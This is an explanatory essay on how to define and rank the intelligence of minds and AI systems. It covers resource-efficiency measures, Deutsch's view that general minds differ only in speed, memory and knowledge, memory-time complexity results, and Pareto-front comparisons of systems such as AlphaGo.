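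One defence is that a sensible AI would never get so little from extra resources. With three times the hardware, it could run three copies of itself and do three times as much. That works if there are three separate jobs to do, but three blind guessers working on a single problem gain only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, over one. Many AI methods also have diminishing returns, so the ratio tends to favour small systems. By this measure an ant may well be more intelligent than a mouse, because the mouse's brain is far larger. Legg and Hutter avoided such results by treating efficiency as a separate property.

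The paradox disappears if both versions get the same budget. An upgraded AI that goes back to its original hardware is the original AI again, so neither is smarter. This comparison requires no division, and it keeps what is right about the ledger objection, because neither system gets credit for having more hardware. But someone has to choose the budget, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

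### Chollet: skill per unit of information

The resource in the ratio can also be knowledge instead of computing. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and that the system may still be useless at anything else.

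For a single task, the core of the formula is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

- Skill is the average result that the trained program gets in test situations.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond what the training and the system's starting knowledge already cover. It lies between 0 and 1.

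Chollet expresses the last three as fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks and the possible courses of training.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with 200 of the 1,000 bits and learned 300 more in training, so its denominator is 0.5 and its score is 1.2. The second started with 100 and learned 150 more, so its denominator is 0.25 and its score is 2.4. The second system is twice as intelligent by this measure, although the two are equally skilled.

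Chollet illustrates generalisation with labelled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule fits both points by labelling numbers above zero "true" and all others "false". The test point is −0.1, and its correct label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The short rule discarded information that was needed for the test point. If the simplest program that fits the training data also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the score, which means that a system gets no credit for memorising the answers to a known test.

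The definition counts knowledge as a resource used, whether developers wrote it in or the system learned it. By this measure, Stockfish's skill at chess took a lot of resources, because its network needed so much training. In any case, Chollet would attribute the intelligence to the process that produced the network, and only skill to the finished network.

Chollet's formula leaves out speed and memory. He says others could add computing, time, energy and risk, but he omits them because he thinks information is the most useful factor to include for advancing AI research today. A system that takes a century to learn from ten examples therefore scores the same as one that learns just as much from them in a second.

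Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, rejects defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. By the same definition, machines would already be far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing.

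Chollet does not make this assumption, which would make it pointless for his formula to penalise the use of data. The memorising machines are not a problem for him either, because he counts information rather than hours and gives no credit for memorising. The case of the children is harder for him, because an adult may need fewer examples than a child but also brings more knowledge to the task. The formula penalises that knowledge, so the child could score higher. Whether this refutes the definition depends on how sure one is that adults are smarter than children and not just better informed.

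Chen's best objection is that learning curves can cross. Student A learns faster than student B up to 90% mastery of the material, but more slowly after that. Suppose A reaches 90% after 10 lessons and 95% after 40, while B reaches 90% after 20 lessons and 95% after 25. Chollet compares systems at a fixed level of skill, so A counts as more intelligent if that level is 90%, and B does if it is 95%. The curves for the two minds in Yudkowsky's example could cross in the same way, with operations in place of lessons.

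### Wang: coping with too little

A definition of intelligence can include scarcity without dividing performance by resources. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is stronger than "limited", because a system with limited resources could cope by turning down every task that was too hard for it. Wang rules this out by requiring the system to work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment, and to deal with them even if it has no method for them.

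A pocket calculator is not intelligent at all in this sense, because it has a perfect method and enough time to use it. Stockfish would probably not qualify either. It works under time pressure, but it accepts only chess positions and has a ready-made procedure for them. Wang treats a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct, as the opposite of intelligence, though he accepts that it is usually simpler and more efficient in a world that hardly changes.

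Wang also answers Legg and Hutter, who thought that resource limits had no place in a definition of intelligence. He argues that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by evaluating every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The point about tests is fair, but a time limit doesn't show that working with limited resources is part of what a test measures.

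Wang's definition separates intelligent systems from other machines better than it ranks them. One system can be more intelligent than another if it acquires knowledge in more forms, reorganises it in more complicated ways or adapts more efficiently, but Wang offers no unit for any of these. Success doesn't determine which system is more intelligent, because Wang counts the attempt to adapt as adaptation. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted, even if the future differs from the past and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

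### A single currency for resources

Dividing a system's performance by its total resources requires an exchange rate between resources such as processors and memory, and the choice of rate can change which system ranks as more efficient. Suppose two chess engines are equally strong, but one uses eight processors and one gigabyte of memory, while the other uses two processors and eight gigabytes. If a processor counts for 10 and a gigabyte for 2, the totals are 82 and 36, so the second engine is more efficient. If a processor counts for 2 and a gigabyte for 10, the totals are 26 and 84, so the first engine is more efficient.

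One proposal is to multiply memory by time. In *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2018), van Son adds up the information a machine stores at each step of a computation. A task that takes 50 steps and occupies 1,000 bits throughout uses 50,000 bit-steps. The total includes the machine itself, because wiring a procedure into a chip is another way of programming it. Each transistor counts as about 8 bits, 1 for whether it is on or off and 7 for the roughly 100 ways the designer could have connected it.

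By this measure, a desktop computer from 2007 provides about 10^18 byte-steps per second. A human brain provides 3 × 10^18 if its synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, are passive, and around 10^21 if they do some computing. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* provides about 5 million, a sixth as many as one human brain cell.

The method also shows how much a good design can reduce the resources a task needs. In June 1998 a US official told a Senate subcommittee that 14,000 Pentium-level computers had taken four months to decrypt one message with a 56-bit key. Later that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, recovered a 56-bit key in 56 hours with 1,536 custom chips, at a cost of less than $250,000. According to van Son, the Pentium-level computers would have supplied 4.4 × 10^27 byte-steps, while the custom chips supplied only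 1.2 × 10^20, less than a thirty-millionth as much.

But multiplying memory by steps also sets an exchange rate between them, since half the memory always makes up for twice the steps, whether or not any program could make that trade. The total also depends on how often one counts stored information. If the 18.4 terabytes of chess endgame tables were counted at every step, three billion times a second, their total would be about 55,000 times that of the whole desktop computer. If they were counted only when an engine consulted them, 100 times a second, they would add less than 0.2% to the computer's total. Van Son left disks out of the desktop estimate because it was unclear what clock speed to use for them. The measure also leaves out input and output, so it can't account for bandwidth. Van Son accepts that it doesn't track costs in money and that comparing brains with silicon chips yields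 little immediate insight.

Energy looks more objective, since every computer uses some. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power consumption by its weighted performance on a set of tasks. A system that draws 200 watts and scores 0.5 needs 400 watts per unit of intelligence. One that draws 60 watts and scores 0.3 needs 200, so it is more efficient despite its lower score. Landauer's principle also sets a physical minimum for energy use, because erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

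Real machines use far more, and how much more depends on the hardware. Perrier considers one neural network, with identical weights, running on an ordinary processor, on a graphics chip and on a neuromorphic chip, whose artificial neurons do work only when they are active. The graphics chip should need fewer watts per unit of intelligence than the ordinary processor, and the neuromorphic chip fewer still. A system's score therefore depends on how well its chip is made as well as how well it is programmed. The measure also gives too little weight to the resources behind stored knowledge. A disk full of endgame tables draws about as much power as an empty one, and the formula doesn't include the energy used to compute the tables. Perrier's theoretical lower limits also assume that a system's intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it carries out. He acknowledges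 that it is unclear how generally this holds.

Economists use market prices to add up unlike things. Yudkowsky objected in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that this "palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Someone still has to value the resources, and may do it badly. Prices also change for reasons unconnected with any program. If memory chips become cheaper, a program that uses a lot of memory becomes more intelligent per dollar without any change in what it does. And since prices come from a particular economy, nobody can use them to judge how smart that economy is. A more powerful system might value the same resources differently.

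A system's own behaviour might supply the exchange rate instead. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-run AI would balance its resources, so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would gain it nothing. An observer could then try to infer how much each resource is worth to the AI. But if the AI treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, Yudkowsky notes, the observer can't tell whether memory is really twice as valuable or the AI is just bad at using its processor. A second AI might have a different rate, which would leave no common unit for comparing the two.

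Prices are still the right measure for a buyer. A company choosing between the two equally strong engines has to pay for processors and memory at today's rates, and it can pick the cheaper engine without deciding which is smarter.

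## The view that general minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that minds general enough to do science differ only in speed, memory and what they have learned, and that none can understand anything the others never could. He includes people, intelligent aliens and future AIs with the same general ability. If he is right, knowing how much of one resource makes up for a shortage of another would be enough to compare the intelligence of such minds.

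The opposing view is that minds also differ in quality, meaning whatever difference in results would remain if their speed, memory, input-output and knowledge were equal. Chess programs clearly differ in quality, since alpha-beta search beats plain minimax on the same machine. Deutsch can accept this, because a chess engine cannot change its program. A mind that can change its own methods can learn a better program, so for that mind the program counts as knowledge. For example, a person who looks up names by reading an alphabetical list from the top can learn to start in the middle.

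### Deutsch's argument

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides the argument into a half about hardware and a half about software. The hardware half starts from the work of the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 he described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. Ordinary computers can do this too, which is why a phone can run games written for an old console with a different processor. Computer scientists call such a machine universal because, with enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.

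A brain is universal in this sense because a person can follow a table of rules with pencil and paper. Deutsch concludes that all hardware limits on human thought "boil down to speed and memory capacity". He told the investor Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that the same is true of visitors from Alpha Centauri. Their computers could be faster and have more memory, "but that's it". People can also raise both limits. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

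Deutsch argues that even if love or mathematical insight needs special hardware in the brain, a computer could replace that hardware. Suppose that one part of the brain produces mathematical insight, and that someone is born without that part. It affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could take its place. This step relies on physics as well as mathematics, because it assumes that a computer can compute what any physical object will do. Deutsch thinks the best current physics supports this assumption.

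The software half is about whether some ideas are ones people could never understand, however much hardware they added. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that there are such ideas. Just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, people may be unable to understand whatever lies beyond it. Deutsch thinks that people can create any explanation that any other being can. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that believing in things beyond human explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural.

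If both halves are right, the remaining differences are in knowledge. Deutsch has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Nothing about the friend's brain prevents him. Deutsch thinks an ape could have a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. An ape has less memory than a person, but people use only part of theirs at any moment.

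Patel thought that differences between people counted against this view. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that hardware faults can't be that common, so the cause must be in their software, perhaps because they grew up in a culture with other concerns. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that both twins have, and that this treatment might affect the twins' scores.

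Deutsch's suggestion is possible, but nobody has identified the trait, and inherited ability is a simpler explanation. The twins still don't settle the matter, because they might have inherited similar speed or memory, which are resources that Deutsch allows to differ between people. He also accepts that people can inherit software. But this gives him so many ways to explain a difference that it is hard to say what fact about people's abilities could count against him.

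### Running a program and finding one

The claim about hardware does not support the claim about software. A universal computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but it has to be given the program, whereas a mind that creates explanations has to come up with the right idea by itself. A new phone could run a program that does physics, if one exists, but it cannot explain anything until someone installs that program. Stockfish also runs on universal computers, but it can only play chess.

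Deutsch is aware of this, since he treats the two halves separately, but his reply to Rees doesn't show that every general mind can find the explanation for everything in the world, even if there always is one. The aliens might have an explanation that people could never reach, without anything supernatural being involved.

He could answer that people would be able to work through the aliens' explanation step by step, however long it was, but people can carry out steps without understanding them. Someone who executed Stockfish's program by hand would produce superb moves and might have no idea why they were good. To understand the moves, that person would have to reduce billions of steps to a few ideas that a human can hold in mind, and no theorem about computers guarantees that this is possible.

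### Hall on unlimited learning

Whether people have this further ability is partly a question of evidence. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the AI researcher John Storrs Hall examines the question without assuming the answer. He distinguishes universal computing from universal learning, which he defines as the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

Hall also tries to keep speed out of his account of intelligence, but finds this difficult. He predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, better chips would run the same program 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. The program could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall admits that it is hard not to consider such a mind more powerful than a human one.

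Hall's first argument against universal learning is that no known animal is capable of it. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Humans learn in set phases, as with language, and end up with a fairly fixed adult understanding. AI programs had not achieved universal learning either. The most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stopped making progress. This evidence is weaker now, because neural networks have since learned far more widely than any program Hall could examine. Hall also argues that a system needs a bias towards some patterns over others to learn quickly, and that a stronger bias makes its learning less general.

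On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which is the basis of the theoretical agent AIXI. The method can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but computers can approximate it, and Hall sees no barrier to better and better approximations.

Hall also cites the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours but whose technology, by his account, stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. They disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. He thinks only a difference in kind can explain such a large difference in results, and that a general ability to learn would be enough. Larger groups or better ways of passing on knowledge might also explain it.

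Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. Individual people have limited memories, grow old and get set in their ways. The scientific community replaces its members and its theories, and Hall sees no upper limit to what it can learn. He argues that if engineers can build a machine as capable as one person, they can build one that imitates the whole community, so human-level intelligence would be enough. But failing to see a limit is weak evidence that none exists. Hall warns that individuals may feel unlimited because they don't notice what they miss, and the warning applies to communities too.

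Hall does not think that every person's mind is universal. He suggests that the average person may be "just below the level of universality", because a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. The 140 figure is a rough guess, and Hall notes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. But if there is any such threshold, people differ qualitatively, and Deutsch is wrong about individuals even if he is right about science as a whole. Hall concludes that if human intelligence is universal, machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

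### Fast dogs

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that machines could differ from us in speed alone or in other ways as well. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely thinks faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would experience two weeks as 38,000 years, and Vinge expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

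Deutsch would agree about the dog, because he doesn't think animals create explanations. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle from a countertop, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch credited this to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes, like the one that guides a wolf through a forest it has never seen.

The disagreement is therefore about whether there is another step above people. Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence formula with Legg, sides with Vinge in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He says that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale. Deutsch thinks there is only one step that matters and that people have already taken it. The comparison between humans and dogs doesn't settle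 the disagreement, because it shows that one step exists but not whether there is a second.

In *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a sped-up human or dog brain would be a superintelligence. He noted that any normal person could act as a universal computer, given "enough scrap paper, time and patience". If everything a superintelligence does is computable, a person who followed the right rules quickly enough could do it too. He guessed that the rules would be short enough to memorise.

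He thought dogs could also do this, and described how. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. Someone then copies their brains onto an enormous computer, where the virtual dogs run along a virtual tape with the instructions written on one side. The majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees, perhaps because it is bored, gets a virtual electric shock. With a suitable program on the tape, the dogs could simulate the brain of a human genius.

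Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, answered the next day in *Re: Genius dogs* (Sandberg, 1997), distinguishing the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind improves only the second, he wrote, so a dog copied onto a computer remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. The poodles in the recipe are no more intelligent than neurons, and the intelligence is at a higher level.

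Sandberg is right about the poodles, because the same twenty dogs would produce brilliant or meaningless output depending on the program on the tape. The ability therefore comes from the program. Bostrom's recipe shows that very simple parts can run any program, but not that a mind able to run a program is as smart as one that already has it.

Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises them:

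- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

A thousand people take a thousand times as many steps per second as one person, so a collective superintelligence has a lot of speed, but it can use that speed only on work its members can divide. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

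Bostrom thinks that each of the three forms of superintelligence is best at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually create the other two. For example, a speed superintelligence could use its extra time to design a mind of higher quality. He therefore says that the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. Deutsch means something close to indirect reach when he says that people and AIs have the same range. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Bostrom mostly compares what minds can do as they are, while Deutsch compares what they could eventually do.

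### One step per second

"Eventually" can mean a very long time for a person with scrap paper. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain carries out 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. If a machine runs at the lower of these speeds, and a person works through its program by hand at one step per second without sleeping, one second of the machine's work takes the person 10^15 seconds. That is about 32 million years, roughly 100 times as long as our species has existed. At one slip per million steps, the person would also make a billion mistakes, and Bostrom's majority vote was meant to prevent this kind of problem.

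More people would help if they could divide the work. Eight billion people could do 10^15 steps in about 35 hours, provided they never had to wait for one another's results. If every step depended on the one before, they would be no faster than one person.

In Deutsch's sense, a difference of this size is only a difference in speed, because the person and the machine go through the same steps and reach the same result. For most other purposes it is more than that, because nobody can use an answer that arrives after 32 million years. Deutsch partly concedes this when he says we couldn't solve some delivery-route problems within the age of the universe.

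Those problems also show why a better program helps more than any fixed increase in speed. A driver with 31 towns to visit can order them in about 8 × 10^33 ways. A computer that checked 10^15 orders per second would need about 260 billion years, nearly 20 times the age of the universe. Each extra town multiplies the number of orders, so a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only two more towns in about the same time. Better programs, which rule out most routes without checking them, have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of places. Deutsch would call such a program knowledge, which a slower mind could learn. A mind that hasn't learned it can't realistically become fast enough to compensate.

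### What a small memory rules out

The person doing the calculation by hand would also need paper. Recording all 10^15 steps at 100 steps per sheet would make a stack more than twice as tall as the distance to the Moon. But most of the record soon becomes useless, and the person can erase it and reuse the paper. A machine can likewise reuse memory but not time, as *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (Computational Complexity blog, 2025) notes.

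For nearly 50 years, the best general result was that any computation of t steps can be done with about t / log t memory. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that about √(t log t) is enough. For 10^15 steps, this reduces the memory from about 20 trillion symbols to about 220 million, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, which the theorem doesn't specify. At 3,000 symbols per sheet, 220 million symbols would fill a stack of paper 7.5 metres high.

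In the proof, Williams divides the computation of a Turing machine with several tapes into blocks of b steps. During one block the machine can reach only a short stretch of each tape, so its outcome depends on just a few earlier blocks. Those depend on earlier blocks in turn, forming a tree of calculations with the final answer at its root.

Suppose the computation has a million steps and b is 1,000. The tree then has about 1,000 levels, and each outcome takes up about 1,000 symbols. The obvious method stores outcomes at every level, which needs about a million symbols and saves no memory. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that reuses one working area of about 1,000 symbols and stores only about 10 more symbols per level, for a total of about 11,000. Larger blocks need a larger working area but give a shorter tree, and the best choice of b balances the two.

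Cook and Mertz drew on research into catalytic computing, in which a machine may use memory that is already full, as long as it restores the original contents afterwards. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) proves that, for at least one task, borrowing memory this way greatly reduces the free memory a machine needs. Full memory can therefore be useful, so comparing two systems by their free memory can be misleading.

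Williams's method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. It repeats the same work many times, and for blocks of b steps, some of its calculations take roughly 2^b steps. If b is 220 million, 2^b has more than 60 million digits. The person who needed 32 million years would have a manageable pile of paper but would never finish.

Limited memory therefore rules out less than experts had believed if time is unlimited, but it still rules some things out. If m bits are enough to record everything about a machine's state, the machine has at most 2^m possible states. After that many steps it must have stopped or started repeating itself, so more time is useless. A theorem from 1965 also implies that some problems can be solved with one amount of memory but not with a much smaller amount, however long the machine runs. Speed and memory are thus separate limits. A person without paper can't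 make up for the missing memory by thinking for longer, and Deutsch's argument needs both speed and memory to be expandable.

Williams's 2025 proof covered ordinary computers, which can jump to any place in memory, only if the pattern of jumps is predictable in advance. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams announced joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond machines with several tapes.

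### Speeding up the mind or the world

How much a mind gains from speed also depends on how fast its environment runs. Hutter imagines an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up equally, their exchanges stay the same, and without an outside clock there is no effect at all. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but has fewer observations.

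This last case shows that Deutsch's list of hardware limits leaves out input-output bandwidth. A mind running a million times faster than a person would wait more than 2,700 of its own years for the result of a one-day experiment. A camera that supplies ten million bits per second would give it only ten bits per second of its own time, less than a person can type. No amount of thinking can replace the experiment's result unless the mind already knows enough to predict it.

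Extra thinking also helps some programs more than others. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better results with more computing, and that in simple, well-defined tasks some become perfect in the limit. In more realistic tasks, which usually involve learning, they tend to level off below the best possible result. Sandberg's distinction is therefore too sharp. A chess engine finds better moves with more time, whereas a dog's thinking would presumably level off early. Deutsch in effect claims that human thinking never levels off for good, as long as people can keep adding memory and knowledge.

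Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that respond identically to every input is more intelligent. He leaves the question open and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Legg and Hutter's formula ignores thinking time, so it gives both programs the same score. But if the world keeps changing while they compute, the two programs behave differently, because the timing of an action is part of behaviour. Two chess programs that always choose the same moves play equally well by post, but the slower one may run out of time in a one-minute game.

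Minimax and alpha-beta search are a pair of this kind as long as both look equally far ahead. If each instead gets an eighth of a second at 500 million positions per second, alpha-beta looks ten half-moves ahead, while minimax looks only about five ahead and plays worse. So the two programs differ in quality of play when the amount of computing is fixed, even though they differ only in speed when the depth of search is fixed. A person who searches by minimax could remove the difference by reading about alpha-beta, so for that person it would be a difference in knowledge, as Deutsch says. A chess engine can't do that, so it needs a programmer to change its program.

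## The view that there is no single ranking

Alpha-beta search is never worse than minimax, though whether it is better or only faster depends on what one holds fixed. In many other comparisons, each system does better than the other on some task or with some budget. Some researchers conclude that systems can't all be placed in one order of intelligence. They still rank the pairs in which one system is clearly ahead, which gives a partial ordering of the kind Yudkowsky thought he might have to accept.

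### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a tester gives three invented systems logic puzzles and translation tasks, allows either a minute or an hour for each task, and scores the results out of 100.

| System | Puzzles, one minute | Puzzles, one hour | Translation, one minute | Translation, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 45 | 95 |

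A does at least as well as B in every column and better in three of them, so A dominates B. We can rank these two without deciding how much a puzzle or a minute is worth. A and C can't be ranked this way, because A leads in three columns but C is far ahead at translation when given an hour.

If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. But dominance is only a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked, whereas in a total order such as height, every pair is either ranked or tied. Being unranked is different from being tied. Like A and C, B and C are unranked, since B is better at puzzles and C at translation. If unranked systems were equal, A would equal C and C would equal B, so A would equal B, even though A dominates B.

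The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A and C. B scores below A under any positive weights, so someone who cares only about these scores has no reason to choose it. Choosing between A and C, however, requires weights. Averaged over the two time budgets, A scores 70 on puzzles and 55 on translation, while C scores 45 and 70. A wins by 67 to 50 if puzzles count for 80% of the total, but C wins by 65 to 58 if translation does. The ranking also depends on the time budget. With the two tasks weighted equally, A leads by 55 to 37.5 when the systems have a minute, and C leads by 77.5 to 70 when they have an hour.

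The most common way to combine many results into one is a weighted average, according to Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2016). Legg and Hutter's formula is an example. A tester can also rank systems by their worst result, which puts A first with 50, or by their best, which puts C first with 95. Ranking by best result also ties A and B at 80, although A dominates B.

The "no free lunch" theorems provide a more radical argument against rankings. Under certain assumptions about how likely each problem is, no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, a program gains nothing by predicting a tenth head after nine heads. Hernández-Orallo thinks people often misread these theorems. The theorems require a problem and its exact opposite to be equally probable, which is implausible in a world with physical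 laws and living things. With more realistic probabilities, some methods do better on average than others.

Dominance has its own weakness, because it becomes rarer as the table gains columns. If scores were random and never tied, the probability that one of two systems dominated the other would be 1/8 with four columns, but only about 1 in 500,000 with twenty. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than that. Still, anyone who wants to deny that one system is smarter than another can keep adding tasks until the weaker system does better on one.

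### Eight resources and AlphaGo

A comparison can also include the resources each system needs. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists eight that AI systems often need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human effort (which the paper calls manipulation), computation, network facilities and calendar time. Computation and hardware roughly cover speed and memory, data and knowledge cover what a system knows, and network facilities supply part of its input and output. The rest mostly go into building a system rather than limiting it while it works.

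A particular user can still reduce all this to one number, a utility:

U(ψ, r₁, r₂, …, r₈).

Here ψ is performance, and r₁ to r₈ are the amounts used of the eight resources, in the order above. In simple cases the utility is the benefit of the performance minus the cost of each resource. The user only has to be able to compare any two options and have no circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each user then has a complete ranking, but different users have different rankings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a discovery that makes a system slightly faster but needs far more computing. A large technology company may gain a lot from it, while a start-up may gain almost nothing.

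The ranking can also depend on how many people use a system. Suppose one speech recogniser costs $1 million to develop and $100 to adapt to each user's voice, while an equally accurate one costs $2 million and needs no adapting. The first is cheaper for 5,000 users, at $1.5 million, but more expensive for 20,000, at $3 million.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested their method on programs that play the board game Go, all built by the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go in a similar way.

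The comparison used three measures, which were Elo rating, total computing for training and playing, and human input. Human input was the Elo rating of the players from whom a program had learned. The programs ran on different chips, so their computing had to be converted to a common scale. One of Google's second-generation chips for neural networks counted as 3 of the first generation, 36 graphics chips or 180 ordinary processors.

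AlphaGo Fan drops off the Pareto front because AlphaGo Zero plays better, needs less computing and learned without human games. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero stay on it. Zero also plays better than Lee and used no human games, so Lee must stay on the front because it needs less computing.

AlphaZero isn't on the front either, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that it was still a breakthrough because it can play several games, an ability that none of the three measures covers. If a column for chess were added, AlphaZero would return to the front, because the other four programs can't play chess. Whether a system is on the front therefore depends on the choice of columns, much as a total depends on the choice of weights. The researchers had to leave out software, built-in knowledge of Go and several other resources because the published papers on these programs gave too little information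 about them.

In a second case study, on programs that play Atari video games, a simple linear method stayed on the front alongside much stronger programs because it needed so little computing. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that often neither of two techniques is better and that "they just cover different regions of the multidimensional space". Someone who owns two such systems can use each where it is stronger. A user with both A and C, for instance, could score 60, 80, 50 and 95, which dominates all three systems in the table, but would have to pay for both.

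Their main recommendation was that researchers report how results change with resources, as well as the best result. Researchers have followed this only in part. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), for example, gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, which in effect gave it more memory during the task.

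Single numbers are still popular. The research group Epoch AI rates models on one overall index, which puts GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150.0 and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 at 162.5. Some models score too close together to rank with confidence, even on this index. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, and its margin of error of a few points on either side overlaps almost completely with that of Claude Fable 5.

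### A test that adapts to the subject's speed

A fixed limit on time or output can hide what a subject can do. The physicist Stephen Hawking lost his speech and communicated slowly, through facial movements and a speech generator, so a test with a tight time limit would have rated him far too low. Doctors believed that Scott Routley, a Canadian patient, was in a vegetative state until brain scans showed that he could answer yes-or-no questions, giving one bit per answer, by imagining things. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use such cases to argue that a test should keep the task the same for everyone but fit the interface to the subject.

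They had earlier designed a test that also adjusts its speed to the subject. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, the subject earns rewards in a series of environments. The first environments are very simple, and the complexity and speed of later ones depend on how well the subject is doing. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate result. The final score reflects the complexity and speed the subject reached, rather than its average reward over all environments.

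A slow but deep thinker can therefore show its depth, and a fast but shallow one can show its speed. But the score still combines the two, so the designers have to decide how much extra speed makes up for simpler environments. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also suggest making tests more universal by taking a subject's best result over many configurations. In the table, C would then get credit for its 95 in translation, but the result would not show that it needed an hour.

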